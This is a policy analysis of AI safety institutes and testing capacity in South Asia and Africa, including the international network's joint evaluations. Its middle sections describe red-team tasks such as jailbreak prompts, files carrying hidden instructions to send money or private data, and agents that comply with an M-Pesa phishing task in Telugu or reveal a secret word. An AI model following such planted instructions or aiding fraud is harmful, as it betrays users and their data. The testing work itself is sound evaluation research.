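Several South Asian governments had a comparable push from outside but have no safety institute. In February 2026, 92 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration on AI at the summit in New Delhi. Ten months later, Shareef (2026), a former minister of state in the Maldives, reviewed what the region had done about the declaration in *South Asia's smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year* and found more statements than institutions.

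Pakistan's cabinet approved a national AI policy in July 2025, but the policy stalled. The government was still revising the membership of the council meant to direct it, and the provinces had not answered requests for their views. The ministry sought nominations in February 2026, the same month in which Pakistan adopted an Islamabad AI Declaration. Shareef found no public record of the council's members or meetings by the end of the year. The council is meant to handle policy and funding, so it would not be a testing body even if it were working.

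In the Maldives, the president announced an AI bill in April, but by early December it had not appeared on parliament's public list. MINDCo, a Maldivian digital organisation, and the Bank of Maldives held a seven-day public vote on 23 proposed uses of AI in government. The vote counted for 30 percent of the score, alongside an expert jury and a live audience. Shareef found no final results and no account of which systems went into service.

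Bhutan is building AI capability before oversight. DHI InnoTech, part of the state's holding company, is developing a national AI platform that will at first run on foreign companies' models. Moving the platform to domestic hardware depends on funding Bhutan doesn't yet have.

The visible work in all three countries has domestic sponsors (a ministry, a bank and a state company). Each government seems to have asked for AI policy or AI services rather than a safety institute, so these cases show only that endorsing a declaration does not lead a state to create an institute. They provide little evidence about what would happen to an institute if somebody funded it. Shareef also notes that narrow measures moved faster. Sri Lanka launched an AI framework for universities, and Nepal's Supreme Court endorsed a policy that allows AI in court services but leaves the writing of judgments to judges.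 An evaluation unit with one defined task, such as testing the chatbots a ministry buys, might have better prospects in the region than a national institute.

India contrasts with the smaller states because neither size nor money is the obstacle. In January 2025 the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced an AI safety institute under the IndiaAI Mission, with a hub that would work through universities and other partners. A Hindustan Times opinion article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (1 October 2026), was still calling for one. India does have some expertise, since the Indian Institute of Technology Madras was its partner in Singapore's red teaming challenge. It appears to have an announced institute and capable universities, but no central body that outsiders recognise as doing the job. Work spread among universities is easy to overlook, so the article may understate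 what those partners do.

### State capacity or the manner of seeding

State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions with its own staff, money and rules, seems at first to explain most of these results. Singapore, Canada and Australia have known public budgets for their institutes, while Kenya, Namibia and Eswatini do not. If three of these six countries had been chosen at random to have budgets, the chance of choosing exactly the three richest would be one in twenty.

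Kenya and Australia are the best pair for comparison, because both joined the network without an institute. A year later Australia had funded one, whereas Kenya's still has no known budget or host. The network's invitation can't explain that difference. Capacity probably explains much of it, though Australia also had decades of close technical cooperation with British and American agencies, which made the model more familiar.

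Berkowitz and colleagues' coding of legal history, which groups Singapore with Kenya, explains Singapore's success less well than their proposed mechanism, local adaptation. Singapore adapted the foreign idea to a centre and tools it had already built. It could not have done so without them, so its success is equally consistent with either explanation, local adaptation or existing capacity.

India is the main counterexample to an explanation based on capacity alone. It has engineers, universities and a funded national programme, yet twenty months after the announcement people were still calling for the institute. Capacity evidently allows a government to set up an institute if it wants one badly enough, but does not make it want one.

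Rich governments don't need foreign grants to start an institute, so foreign money goes mostly to countries with weaker administrations. More cases of the same kind would therefore not separate the effect of foreign seeding from that of state capacity. Separating them would require a capable state whose institute began on a foreign grant, or a poor state that built its own testing programme and joined the network afterwards. None of the countries discussed here fits either description.

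The measurements are also uneven. Rich governments publish budgets more readily, so part of the one-in-twenty pattern may reflect record-keeping. Singapore's institute has had thirty months to produce something, while Eswatini's centre has had less than six weeks. Informanté reports a score of 33.28 for Namibia on an index of government readiness for AI, but countries often score higher on such indexes for having an AI strategy, so the scores are a poor independent measure of whether a country can carry one out.

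Namibia may eventually provide one of the missing cases. Namibians asked for the institute before UNESCO did, and a domestic commission with a legal mandate runs it. If it is testing AI systems for Namibian ministries with domestic funding by 2029, low capacity will look like less of an obstacle than it does now.

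## Who designs and who runs the joint tests

The published reports on the network's joint tests record who wrote the tasks, ran the models and marked the answers. This makes the tests better evidence of what the institutes do than budgets and founding documents, which show what governments have promised them. Members have completed three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, one in ten languages in February 2025 and one of AI agents in July 2025.

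Adan and colleagues coded each member's role in all three exercises and had found no further ones by October 2026. UK AISI also mentioned none when it reported on the members' meeting in July 2026, though it listed new papers from Singapore, Canada and France. The newest records of members' roles are therefore nearly a year and a half old.

### What the three exercises tested

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the pilot as a proof of concept for the network's first meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot and tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one benchmark in 14 languages, and the model did far better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. Other members gave "input", but the report does not name them, so it is unclear whether anyone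 in Kenya saw the Swahili results before publication.

Members used the language test to find out whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Vij and colleagues took 699 prompts from existing test sets and translated them into nine languages, though some languages got only part of the set. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore's institute used its Moonshot platform to test Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in all ten languages. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Another model marked each answer as acceptable or not. Speakers of the language then marked the answers again, and the published results use the human marks wherever the two disagreed.

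On average, the human markers accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. In Kiswahili, the gap between the two models reached 31 percentage points in at least one category of harm. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters for Kiswahili speakers, but it doesn't reliably show how much, because the figure is the largest of several gaps and comes from a single run.

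The Kenyan markers also found failures that a score would not show. One model wrote that it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Another answer began with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the automated judge did not count it as a refusal.

The agent test was harder to mark, because the marker has to assess every action in the series an agent takes. Seah and colleagues describe two strands, of which Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This strand had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a third party. The remaining requests were innocent but easy to handle unsafely, for instance because several people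 shared the intended recipient's name. Singapore ran two models as agents, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one, and used two more as judges.

Averaged across languages, the larger model passed about 46 percent of the tasks and the smaller one about 23 percent. In Kiswahili the rates were 50.6 and 19.9 percent. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool wrongly, so these rates measure competence as well as safety.

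The results are also hard to compare between languages. On the 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, the larger model passed every time in Kiswahili, but 31 percent of the time in English and 8 percent in Mandarin. Such a large difference probably reflects different marking more than different behaviour. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that markers sometimes disagreed about the same sequence of actions.

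The UK led the other strand, on cybersecurity. British, Australian and EU staff ran two open-source models on 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so a full round with one model could use almost three billion. Kenyan, Canadian and South Korean staff helped analyse the results.

### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

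Adan and colleagues call their framework PAAI, after its four dimensions: power, access, adequacy and independence.

- *Power* consists of design authority and infrastructure authority. Within design authority, they distinguish setting the rules of a test, such as what counts as harm, from supplying tasks or translations under somebody else's rules.
- *Access* covers the terms on which an evaluator can use computing power and models, including how long the arrangement lasts and whether the evaluator runs the models itself.
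- *Adequacy* covers both the rigour of a test and its fit with the place where people will use the AI system.
- *Independence* means that an evaluator can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue without anyone else's approval.

The two kinds of power combine into four configurations.

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
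| Extractive collaboration | Wholly or partly outsiders | Outsiders | Kenya in the agent test |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Outsiders, or nobody | AfroBench, a benchmark for 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | Wholly or partly the evaluator | Sunbird AI's speech study in Uganda |
| Execution without design | Outsiders | The evaluator | The EU's AI Office in the agent test |

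An office that runs joint tests without designing them is not necessarily in a weak position. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) presents running the cybersecurity tests as a contribution of "deep technical expertise", and an office with that expertise could presumably run its own tests too.

To see which positions African evaluators occupy, Adan and colleagues searched for projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They started with more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept twelve projects. Three researchers independently coded every project using public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. They did not publish how often they had disagreed, so readers cannot tell how clear-cut the codes were.

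Only two of the twelve projects had high independence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a system needs to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the study's computing, which took about 20 hours in total on high-end processors. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, and tested models on their own computers and paid cloud services without dedicated funding. Both projects show that a team can control a small evaluation without the budget of a safety institute.

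Other teams designed their tests but depended on companies to run them. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, built the Uhura benchmark by translating questions on science and truthfulness into six African languages. It tested OpenAI and Anthropic models with free credits from OpenAI, where several co-authors worked. IrokoBench, which covers 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of money and computing. Lelapa AI in South Africa trained and tested its own small language model with free Microsoft credits. Adan and colleagues coded Lelapa's control of its resources as partial because Microsoft could withdraw the credits.

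In a Spanish study of fetal ultrasound, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but the design and analysis took place in Spain. The Barcelona team trained its model on one ordinary graphics card, so a lack of hardware did not keep the hospitals out of the analysis. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Google tested medical models on herbal remedies from ten African countries. They used published literature and had no co-author from an African institution. The term "extractive collaboration" fits that study poorly, since nobody in Africa seems to have collaborated on it.

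The remaining projects are AfroBench, Kenya's part in the two later joint tests, Qhala's critique of HealthBench and a Rwandan-led review of AI in universities. The critique and the review involved no model runs, so Adan and colleagues classify them only provisionally.

Adan and colleagues conclude that design authority alone never raised a team's independence above partial. They concede that the link between infrastructure and independence follows partly from their definitions, but it seems to follow entirely from their coding rules. A team counts as partially independent if it controls design and publication but relies on resources that others can withdraw, and as highly independent only if it also controls the running of the test. Under these rules, no team that depended on a provider could have been rated highly independent, however freely it worked.

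A better test would be whether providers have blocked publication or cut off a critical evaluator. Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench all published independently, and Adan and colleagues describe no provider interfering with them. Researchers may still avoid findings that could lead providers to withdraw their credits. Adan and colleagues take this danger seriously, but the twelve projects provide no direct evidence of it. The projects are more useful for showing who holds which resources than how dependence affects the results.

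### Which members ran the models

Adan and colleagues next asked whether this division of work was particular to Africa. They used the same method to code the network's ten members, most of which are rich, in each of three exercises. The United States did not take part in the agent test, so there are 29 records rather than 30. The pilot's report names only its leaders, so seven records are blank and the comparison uses the other 22.

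The numbers below count exercises, out of a possible three, in Adan and colleagues' coding.

| Member | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | Ran the language and fraud tests, wrote the marking guides |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | Led and ran the cybersecurity tests |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | Co-led the pilot |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | Co-led the language test and repeated it in Japanese |
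| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 | Ran Mandarin and cybersecurity tests |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 | Supplied tasks, tried another model and judging prompt |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 | Compared models of different sizes |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | Translated, marked and analysed |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 | Wrote fraud tasks, marked and analysed Kiswahili answers |

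The leading institutes ran the main tests in every exercise. Among the other members, national wealth is a poor predictor of which ones ran models, because Canada is in much the same position as Kenya.

Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, although its government did not announce an institute until that November. It drew on the same five outside organisations for the agent test as for the language test, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

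Canada did run a model in the agent test, though Adan and colleagues recorded none. Canadian staff wrote the report's section on Telugu. They wanted to know whether Granite Guardian, a small model that screens prompts, would catch harmful requests before they reached an agent. They reported that it flagged 99 percent of the Telugu fraud prompts, a figure they could only have obtained by running it. It also flagged 96.5 percent of the leakage prompts, most of which began with an innocent request, so it would probably have obstructed ordinary users too.

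Singapore ran the main Telugu tests, but Canada's institute tested a question of its own in this side experiment. That is closer to independent work than its row of zeros suggests. The two Kiswahili sections describe nothing similar.

A blank in the column for running models can also reflect a sensible division of work. Japan ran its own tests in February but has no recorded runs in July, and it surely did not lose the ability in five months. Canada has a well-funded institute and may have specialised in languages. Adan and colleagues say the documents cannot show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role. Choice is a less convincing explanation for Kenya, which has no known budget for an institute and no recorded run in any exercise.

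The documents are sometimes imprecise about who did what. The Australian department names Japan as a leader of the agent test, while Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the UK. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the language test, credits Singapore, Japan and the UK as lead authors and groups all other members as contributors. That byline does not show the work on Kiswahili, which the longer report credits to Kenya. Some Kenyan model runs could also have gone unreported.

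### Kenya's move from marking answers to writing tasks

In February 2025 Kenyan staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section about them. By July they had also written ten of the agent test's fraud tasks, about one in eight, and the simulated tools for them. Adan and colleagues credit only one other non-leading member, France, with new tasks. France's tasks came from AgentDojo, an existing public benchmark, so Kenya appears to be the only non-leading member that wrote tasks specially for the exercise.

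At least some of the tasks drew on Kenyan life. One was to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan telephone company, and send a customer a fake link for changing their PIN on M-Pesa, Safaricom's mobile money service. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu. Another task was to pose as a salesperson and give a customer a code for making a payment, which both agents did in both languages. One of the automated judges detected the harm in English but missed it in Telugu.

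These results are better evidence of a Kenyan agenda than the choice of fraud as a subject, which Kenya did not make alone. People who live with mobile money know how its frauds work, and their tasks exposed a weakness in a language that nobody on the Kenyan team needed to speak. The tasks were also easy to adapt. For the Hindi version, Singapore's staff replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money.

In Adan and colleagues' terms, Kenya gained authority over content but not over the rules. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks, supplied the marking guides and led the analysis. France, South Korea and Australia also contributed substantially to the design without leading a strand, and each ran models.

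### Where the automated judges failed

Seah and colleagues report that in the agent test, one judge disagreed with human markers about 23 percent of the time on average and the other about 28 percent. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. On the Kiswahili leakage tasks, both judges disagreed with the Kenyan markers about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected from coin tosses. The judges were usually too lenient. One common error was passing an agent that had begun a harmful task and then stopped to ask for more details.

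Adan and colleagues point out that the leading institutes' instruments worked worst in the languages of members with the least control over those instruments. They do not claim that lack of control caused the failures, and the correlation is weak. Kiswahili fits the pattern, as does Telugu, which Canada analysed. Hindi does not, because Singapore was responsible for it and also supplied the instruments.

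The language test fits the pattern even less well. The judge disagreed with humans most often in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, although Japan had co-led the exercise. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with disagreement above 5 percent. In the agent test, disagreement on leakage tasks was 52 and 65 percent in Australia's analysis of Mandarin, higher than the Kiswahili figures. The Australians may have counted unclear cases that the main tally left out. The judges' poor command of some languages and differences in marking are simpler explanations for the disagreement than how authority was distributed.

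It is easier to see why control over the rules matters when a local marker finds that a prompt makes no sense. Canadian staff marked the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a breach of copyright, but the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. The Canadians could point this out and recommend better prompts for the next exercise, but they were working with a test set chosen for ten languages.

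The published pass rates use human marks, so the judges' mistakes do not directly affect them. But the mistakes make testing more expensive, since any serious test in Kiswahili will need Kiswahili speakers to read the answers. This gives the network a practical reason to keep Kenya involved, but it could also keep a small Kenyan team busy with marking instead of learning to run tests.

### Five conditions applied to Kenya

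Adan and colleagues turn their framework into five conditions that a reader can check against a joint test's published record. They apply these conditions to Kenya's part in the agent test.

The condition on design authority requires each participant to lead at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its metrics and scoring. It has been judged partly met, because Kenya wrote tasks but did not lead a category or family. This is a demanding standard, and only two members, Singapore and the UK, clearly met it in July 2025. The results would also have been harder to compare if all nine participants had set their own scoring. Kenya's lack of a leading role is less significant than its use of Singapore's scoring framework even for the ten tasks it wrote.

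To have infrastructure authority, each participant should receive computing power and model access directly. According to the public record, Kenya did not meet this condition, because Singapore ran the tests on its own platform. Cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a single Kiswahili run was a much smaller job than the cybersecurity tests. It consisted of 156 tasks with simulated tools, one of the two agents was an open-weight model, and Moonshot is open-source software. Kenya may have lacked an engineer with time to set up the software, or may have seen no reason to repeat what Singapore was already doing.

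The access condition requires written, multi-year terms that participants can see. Nobody has published such terms for Kenya, which gained access through the exercise. Few African evaluators have a better arrangement. None of the access programmes behind the twelve projects offers long-term access that renews automatically, and the commercial programmes do not disclose their rules on what researchers may publish.

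Adequacy requires tasks that reflect the risks participants face at home, and automated judges that somebody has validated in each language. Adan and colleagues again find the condition partly met. Kenya's tasks included regional frauds, but only ten of them. The organisers checked the judges against Kiswahili speakers, and the judges did badly. That check was much of the validation the condition requires, but the organisers had no reliable judge to replace the ones that failed.

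The independence condition is that participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped to build. Kenyan staff received credit as co-authors, but Adan and colleagues found no documented right to rerun the tests or reuse the material. This matters less for the language test because both models were open-weight and Singapore put the test data and metrics on Moonshot for public use. Kenya could probably repeat the Kiswahili part, or try it on newer open-weight models, without asking another member.

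The agent test would be harder to repeat exactly, because one of the agents was a closed model that its developer could change or withdraw. But most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenyans wrote ten of the rest. The clearest public sign that the team can work without Singapore would be a Kiswahili test that Kenyan staff ran and published themselves, but none has appeared so far.

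## Research and training groups funded by philanthropy and foreign aid

A smaller state that wants to test AI models will probably have to recruit from outside government, because few civil servants know how to test them. Foreign foundations and aid agencies have funded many of the groups that train people to do this work. These groups run fellowships, teach university courses, publish research and help ministries write AI strategies.

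Kenya's official team may already depend on people from such organisations. Stephanie Kasaon was one of the four Kenyans who contributed to the network's joint tests. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, published in August 2025, a month after the test of AI agents, lists her as a member of AI Action Lab. She may have worked on the tests in another capacity, but the affiliation suggests that Kenya found at least some of its testers outside the civil service.

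### Eight groups and their funders

| Group | Start | Known outside money | Domestic support | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Center on AI Governance, South Africa | 2024 | Canada, UK, Germany, foundations | Science department, amount unknown | Active |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, South Africa | 2025 | Canada, UK | Public university as host | Active |
| Responsible AI Lab, Ghana | By early 2025 | Canada, UK, France | Public university as host | Active in 2025 |
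| ILINA Program, Kenya | 2022 | Private donors | None known | Narrower purpose |
| AI Safety South Africa | Unknown | Cooperative AI Foundation | None known | Completed a fellowship |
| AI Safety Argentina | Unknown | Open Philanthropy | Public university as host | Unknown |
| Centre for Responsible AI, India | 2023 | Google | Public institute as host | Active |
| Alignment of Complex Systems, Czech Republic | 2022 | Unknown | Public university as host | Unknown |

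A list like this overrepresents groups that survived, because failures are much harder to find than successes. A group that closes usually stops updating its website and rarely publishes a report on its closure.

The South African centre publishes the fullest accounts. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists eight funders, including Canadian, British and German government bodies, the Gates Foundation, Meta and the University of Cape Town. The centre's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) lists seven. The two new ones are Luminate, a foundation, and South Africa's Department of Science, Technology and Innovation, the only South African ministry on either list. The centre gives no amounts, so the money could have paid for one event or for several salaries.

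By then the centre had a team of 13. It had produced more than 45 publications in a year and was teaching certificate courses with three South African universities. Its three main projects are an observatory on AI in Africa, an index of how responsibly countries govern AI, and the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. All three depend on Canada's IDRC and the British foreign office, so the centre could lose much of its work if either of them left, even though it has seven funders.

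The University of Cape Town leads the hub together with the centre. According to UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*, the university plans AI safety courses for honours students and research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists modest goals: at least six publications, training for 20 or more researchers, and some influence on policy in two African countries. The hub is a year old, so it's too early to judge it against these goals. It can probably move to domestic ownership more easily than the other African groups, because a university that has approved a course and already pays the lecturers can keep teaching it after the grant ends.

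Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, paid for a six-month scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires, a public university in Argentina. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina*, a copy of the grant record, puts the grant at $77,000. The organisers, Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé, planned to pair students with established researchers at the university's Institute of Computer Science. The university presumably paid those researchers already, which would explain the programme's low cost. Six months is too short to tell whether the university would continue the programme without the scholarships.

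A university can keep a group going after a donor leaves, though it can also close the group while donors are still willing to fund it. The Indian centre is part of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and opened with $1 million from Google. The Czech group works at Charles University in Prague. Its leader, Jan Kulveit, previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024 after the university's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money.

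The ILINA Program in Nairobi changed its purpose. In 2024, after running its seminar and fellowship for two years, it covered animal welfare and biological risks as well as AI, and paid each fellow $3,500 (ILINA Program 2024). A later funding request, Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, proposes $12,000 stipends for a fellowship on AI and global catastrophic risk and does not mention animals. The grant was to go through BERI, an American charity that receives and manages money on the programme's behalf as its fiscal sponsor. This arrangement is practical for a small group, but it leaves the money under the control of a body outside Kenya.

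### The aid programme behind three of the groups

The Ghanaian lab, the South African centre and the hub all receive money from Artificial Intelligence for Development, or AI4D. IDRC and Sweden's aid agency launched the programme in 2020 with C$20 million for five years. It paid for three policy research hubs and three university laboratories, among other things.

The United Kingdom replaced Sweden as IDRC's partner for the second phase, which began in 2024. IDRC announced a budget of C$70 million, but FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the British foreign office's review of the first year, gives a budget of £63.6 million (well over C$100 million), of which the UK pays five-sixths.

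The programme did well in its first year by the standards of foreign aid, supporting 19 graduate students against a target of ten. Researchers with AI4D grants helped draft the AI strategies of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. Such researchers have access to government that few foreign advisers could match, even though their own governments don't fund their work.

The count of laboratories is less reliable. FCDO credits the programme with establishing 12 at public universities in 11 countries, but the same review describes those in Nigeria and Ethiopia as "soon to be established". Several months later, IDRC announced the Cape Town hub as the twelfth. Funders' records are good evidence that they committed money to a laboratory, but weaker evidence that anyone was working there.

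Researchers at Ghana's Responsible AI Lab, at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, recorded Ghanaians reading English to make a dataset of regional accents, and the lab's head contributed to the national AI strategy. The lab also won €1.03 million from the French embassy, which would account for about nine-tenths of AI4D's £950,000 target for extra money for the projects it supports. FCDO treats the grant as a sign of the lab's success. The grant makes the lab less dependent on Britain and Canada, but not less dependent on foreign governments overall.

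### What happened when funders left

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its charitable Future Fund, which had opened that February and quickly become a major funder of work on AI risk, collapsed with it. The fund's staff resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy invited affected groups to apply for replacement funding.

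Only two of the eight groups, ILINA and the Prague group, are known to have started by then. Both survived the collapse, but it is unclear whether either was expecting money from the fund, so their survival is weak evidence of how a small group copes when its own donor disappears. Three other groups are known to have started later, so the collapse did not test them.

The aid cuts of 2025 offer better evidence. USAID, the American aid agency, had agreed to help pay for computing power for AI4D's researchers, but the Trump administration then dismantled the agency. By April 2025 the remaining partners were talking to Canada's foreign ministry about new money for computing. USAID was also supposed to spend the $3.8 million that the United States announced at the network's launch, so much of that money may never have reached anyone.

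Some aid workers hoped Britain would make up for the American cuts. Michigan Public (2026) describes the disappointment of Manenji Mangundu, Oxfam's director in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The UK had announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid by about 40 percent, and a year later it planned to cut aid to Africa by more than half over three years. *UK to focus reduced aid budget on conflict-hit countries* (Demony, 2026) reported that the government would spend the savings on defence and give priority to countries affected by conflict. This priority puts researchers in peaceful countries such as Ghana at a disadvantage.

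AI work has so far escaped the worst of these cuts. Britain and Canada announced the Cape Town hub in autumn 2025, more than six months after the first British cut. Britain has also announced a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, described in FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs*. One reason may be that AI has supporters elsewhere in the British government. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* quotes Emily Middleton, a senior official in the UK's science and technology department, who hoped the hub would be a "centre of gravity for African-led research". But AI4D is due to run until March 2029, so the deeper cuts to African aid could still affect it.

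When a foreign funder left, another foreign funder usually replaced it. The UK took Sweden's place in AI4D, and the partners looked to Canada for funding after USAID had gone. None of the eight groups is known to have replaced a lost foreign grant with money from its own government. The South African centre gained a domestic ministry as a funder while keeping its foreign donors. Five of the groups have a public university or institute as host, a form of domestic support that lists of funders seldom include. These hosts may matter more than a small ministry grant because they provide salaries and offices year after year.

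Domestic support can also fail. Argentina's government has cut public university budgets sharply in real terms since 2024, so a foreign grant might now be a steadier source of funding for a programme in Buenos Aires.

### Kenya's dependence on foreign research money

*Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (Thiga, 2026) found that most money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies. The main sources include a joint UK–Kenya fund, Google, IDRC and the Science for Africa Foundation, which the Gates Foundation backs. Thiga, who directs information technology at Egerton University, gives no percentages, so the size of the foreign majority is unclear.

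Kenya's public National Research Fund could pay for research on AI safety. Its first call for AI proposals, issued in 2025, was on cultural heritage. A similar call on testing AI systems in Kiswahili could support university evaluators without a new law or institute. It would also give the country's small testing team funding that doesn't depend on the technology envoy or the network.

Governments may see little reason to make such a call. In the South African centre's survey, based on 3,095 interviews, about two-thirds of people had a very limited understanding of the term "AI". The survey covered only South Africa, but people who barely know what AI is are unlikely to demand that their taxes pay for testing it. Foreign donors can fund work that does not yet have domestic support, but few people at home will object when the donors stop.

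### Where trained people go

No one appears to have published a full count of where these groups' trainees now work. *ILINA Program* named a few destinations in its 2024 call, including a research fellowship at GovAI, a British institute for AI governance. In a later funding request, it claims a good record of placing Africans in top fellowships and leading governance organisations, but gives no numbers.

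Better figures exist for nine larger fellowships, which operate mainly from Europe and the United States. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 fellows with LinkedIn profiles. About a fifth had done at least one other fellowship. Most of those now working in AI safety were at non-profit organisations rather than companies, universities or governments. The author produced the results quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement about who counted as working in the field, and warned readers to treat them as a rough guide. If the British and US governments employ few of these fellows, the governments of smaller states probably employ even fewer.

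In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that emigration weakens AI development in poorer countries because companies in rich countries offer higher salaries and better equipment. They cite an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. That estimate covers AI in general and includes people who leave rich countries, so it can't be applied directly to a fellowship in Nairobi.

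Training programmes can unintentionally encourage people to leave their country. ASH Nigeria, a group with six leaders, wants Africans to shape AI themselves, but nearly all the programmes and communities listed in its *Young African researchers working on AI* are foreign, including fellowships in Cambridge and at Anthropic. Their experienced mentors make them sensible places for a talented Nigerian to learn, but there is no comparable list of Nigerian employers to which graduates could return.

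A programme in a smaller state may also train few local people. AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship in Cape Town for ten researchers, with mentors from Google DeepMind and MIT among others. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, about one applicant in a hundred got a place, and the fellows came from eight countries. Two of those countries are in Africa, so if each fellow counts towards one country, at most four of the ten were African. The fellowship therefore added much less to the local supply of researchers than its location suggests, although strong foreign colleagues may have made it better for the African fellows, and the organisers gained experience that stays in Cape Town.

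The usual reply to the charge of brain drain is that people abroad still help, and the South African centre is good evidence for this. Its chief executive, Rachel Adams, also runs a research centre at Cambridge, and its executive director, Fola Adeleke, teaches at a Canadian university. Both joined the group that led work on South Africa's AI strategy. Adeleke also sat on the committee for Nigeria's strategy, and Adams already had a post at Cambridge when she co-led the drafting of the African Union's. Similarly, CSER's *Cecil Abungu* describes ILINA's coordinator as both a doctoral student at Cambridge and a lecturer at a Nairobi law school.

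These people are founders, though, and have much more reason to stay involved than a 24-year-old who leaves after one fellowship. Helping to draft a strategy is also easier to fit around another job than running a testing team. Distance is a small obstacle to testing, since evaluators can reach most models over the internet. Conflicts of interest are a bigger one, because an engineer at an American AI company can't act as Kenya's independent tester of that company's models.

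A programme can still succeed if it loses some of its people. Suppose a fellowship trains 20 people and 16 move abroad. The remaining four could nearly fill a five-person government evaluation unit, if one existed and they had the skills it needed. Success depends on whether anyone at home is ready to hire them, and the people with the best foreign offers may well be those the unit needs most.

People also return, as Kulveit did when he moved from Oxford to Prague. One career proves little, but Charles University had a place for the group. A returning Kenyan evaluator would have no obvious place to go, because Kenya's planned institute still has no known host.

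### Talent first, or the funder's agenda

Funders can reasonably pay to train people before an institution exists to employ them, because training takes years and an institute without competent staff can only commission work from abroad. FCDO calls AI4D's university laboratories "a long-term, sustainable approach to developing and nurturing local talent". The Australian government's early part in the joint tests supports training people first, since it could draw on five research organisations before it had its own institute.

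The argument is weaker where no local employer can hire the graduates. Australia already had a well-paid research sector that could keep its experts until the government needed them. In Kenya or Nigeria, foreign fellowships are often the next step available, so a grant that only trains people may end up training them for foreign employers. Funders could reduce this risk by paying part of a graduate's salary at a local university or regulator for the first two years, if the host agreed to take over the payments afterwards. The host might not keep its promise, but the funder would find out within two years whether the host wanted to keep the graduate.

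Critics also worry about what the money is for. A discussion in Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) ended with a call for Africans to respond to AI threats themselves rather than wait for the Global North to impose solutions. One speaker, Scott Timcke, thought AI safety was too broad to treat as a technical problem that testing and safeguards could solve. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* reports that speakers at a later panel feared foreign involvement would create dependency instead of local capacity, and that they asked for access to models so they could evaluate them.

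It is difficult to tell from a group's research subjects whether the group or its funders chose them. The Cape Town hub is working with community organisations to record how AI harms women and girls, for example through fake images. This looks like a local priority, since South Africa has very high rates of violence against women, but gender equality is also a priority for AI4D, which sets targets for training researchers in it, so both sides probably wanted the work. A fairer test would be whether the hub could get money for a subject that mattered to its community partners but not to its funders.

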